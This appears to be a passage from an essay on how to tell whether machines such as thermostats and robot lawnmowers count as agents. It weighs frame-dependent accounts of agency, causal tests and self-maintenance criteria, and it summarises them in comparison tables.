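The equations make the boundaries between classes look firmer than they are. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, though engineers often use both names for the same device. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 does need a kind of memory, since at 20 degrees it may be either on or off. They also say we could work out a Class I system's input from its output, but nobody can work out the exact temperature just from knowing that the boiler is running.

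The Class III equation, taken literally, also describes mechanical wear. Each time a mower turns, it wears its wheel bearings slightly, which changes how it responds next time. This doesn't refute the proposal, which offers only a necessary condition, but it means that a drifting loop could be a sign of either learning or wear.

### Is agency only in the eye of the observer?

The verdicts so far have changed with the list of devices, the boundary and the choice of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues and treat adaptation as a condition of its own, which gives four. For each one, they say, an observer has to make a choice, and together these choices form a frame of reference:

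| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example on a mower |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | What belongs to the system | Whether the dock is part of C |
| Being the source of its actions | Which causes to include | Whether to include the designer |
| A goal | What makes a goal meaningful | Whether "make exactly these turns" counts |
| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | Whether turning towards a moved beacon is adapting |

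The argument about goals is the most persuasive. We could say that a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock. Research on inferring goals from behaviour supports this argument. Any behaviour is consistent with a goal that assigns zero value to every outcome, so we need some further principle to rule such goals out.

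Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it can't be an objective feature of the system. But speed also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train doing 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Once an observer has chosen to measure from the ground, the speed is 105, whatever number they would prefer. Similarly, once we have decided to test C without its designer, our wishes don't affect whether it avoids the faulty dock. Dennett also holds that belief is objective, although we can discern it only by taking the intentional stance and seeing whether the predictions succeed.

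The comparison has a weakness because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues offer nothing similar. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive power might guide the choice.

Their argument about boundaries may also prove less than they think. They show that we can draw the boundary around a person with a stick in more than one place. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that a cell makes its own membrane, so one of its possible boundaries is better than the others no matter who is observing. This reply doesn't apply to a mower, because its boundary was made in a factory.

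So the question of agency is still useful, at least for machines, even though the answer depends on the frame. A tester can repeat a test under several frames that suit the purpose and report whether the verdict changes. Mower A ignores the moved dock whether or not we count the dock as part of it. C's verdict on the causal test depends on whether we include the designer, so "C is an agent" is incomplete until we say whether we did.

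### What the tests leave out

| System | From its path | Causal test, alone | Causal test, with its maker | Information class | Feeds or repairs itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Either | Fails | Passes | I or II | No |
| A | Device | Fails | Passes | No input from the lawn | No |
| B | Device | Fails | Passes | Probably II | No |
| C | Depends on the rival devices | Fails | Passes | II | Recharges from the mains |
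| C with learning | Depends on the rival devices | Passes while it learns | Passes | III | Recharges from the mains |
| F, with fixed rules | Depends on the rival devices | Fails | Passes | II | Both |
| Sheep | Agent | Passes | Passes, with natural selection as the maker | III | Both |

F does no better than an ordinary C on any of these tests, and the learning version of C does better than F on two. None of the tests takes account of where the energy comes from. If D and a battery mower that its owner recharges every night follow the same path across the lawn, Orseau and colleagues' calculation gives them the same probability of being agents.

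If we made "stay charged" the goal to account for energy, the score would still measure how well that goal predicts the machine's choices, not whether the machine gets enough energy. A mower that digested its clippings might get the highest possible score by always steering for the longest grass, while collecting only a fifth of the energy it used. A solar buoy can't change how much sun falls on it, so its goal-directedness towards sunlight is zero.

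Looking for beliefs about the battery does not help either. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever a system successfully regulates something, an observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its environment, though these may be trivial. The theorem holds whether the system regulates its surroundings or its own internal state, so it applies both to a thermostat keeping a room warm and to C keeping its battery charged.

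*A Matter of Time* (2026) makes upkeep part of its theory instead. It defines a system as autonomous if the system itself regenerates the constraints that make it up, and it defines goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the system's continued viability. To apply these definitions to a mower, we would have to know which of its parts wear out, how quickly, and what replaces them, none of which the neighbour can see from behind the hedge.
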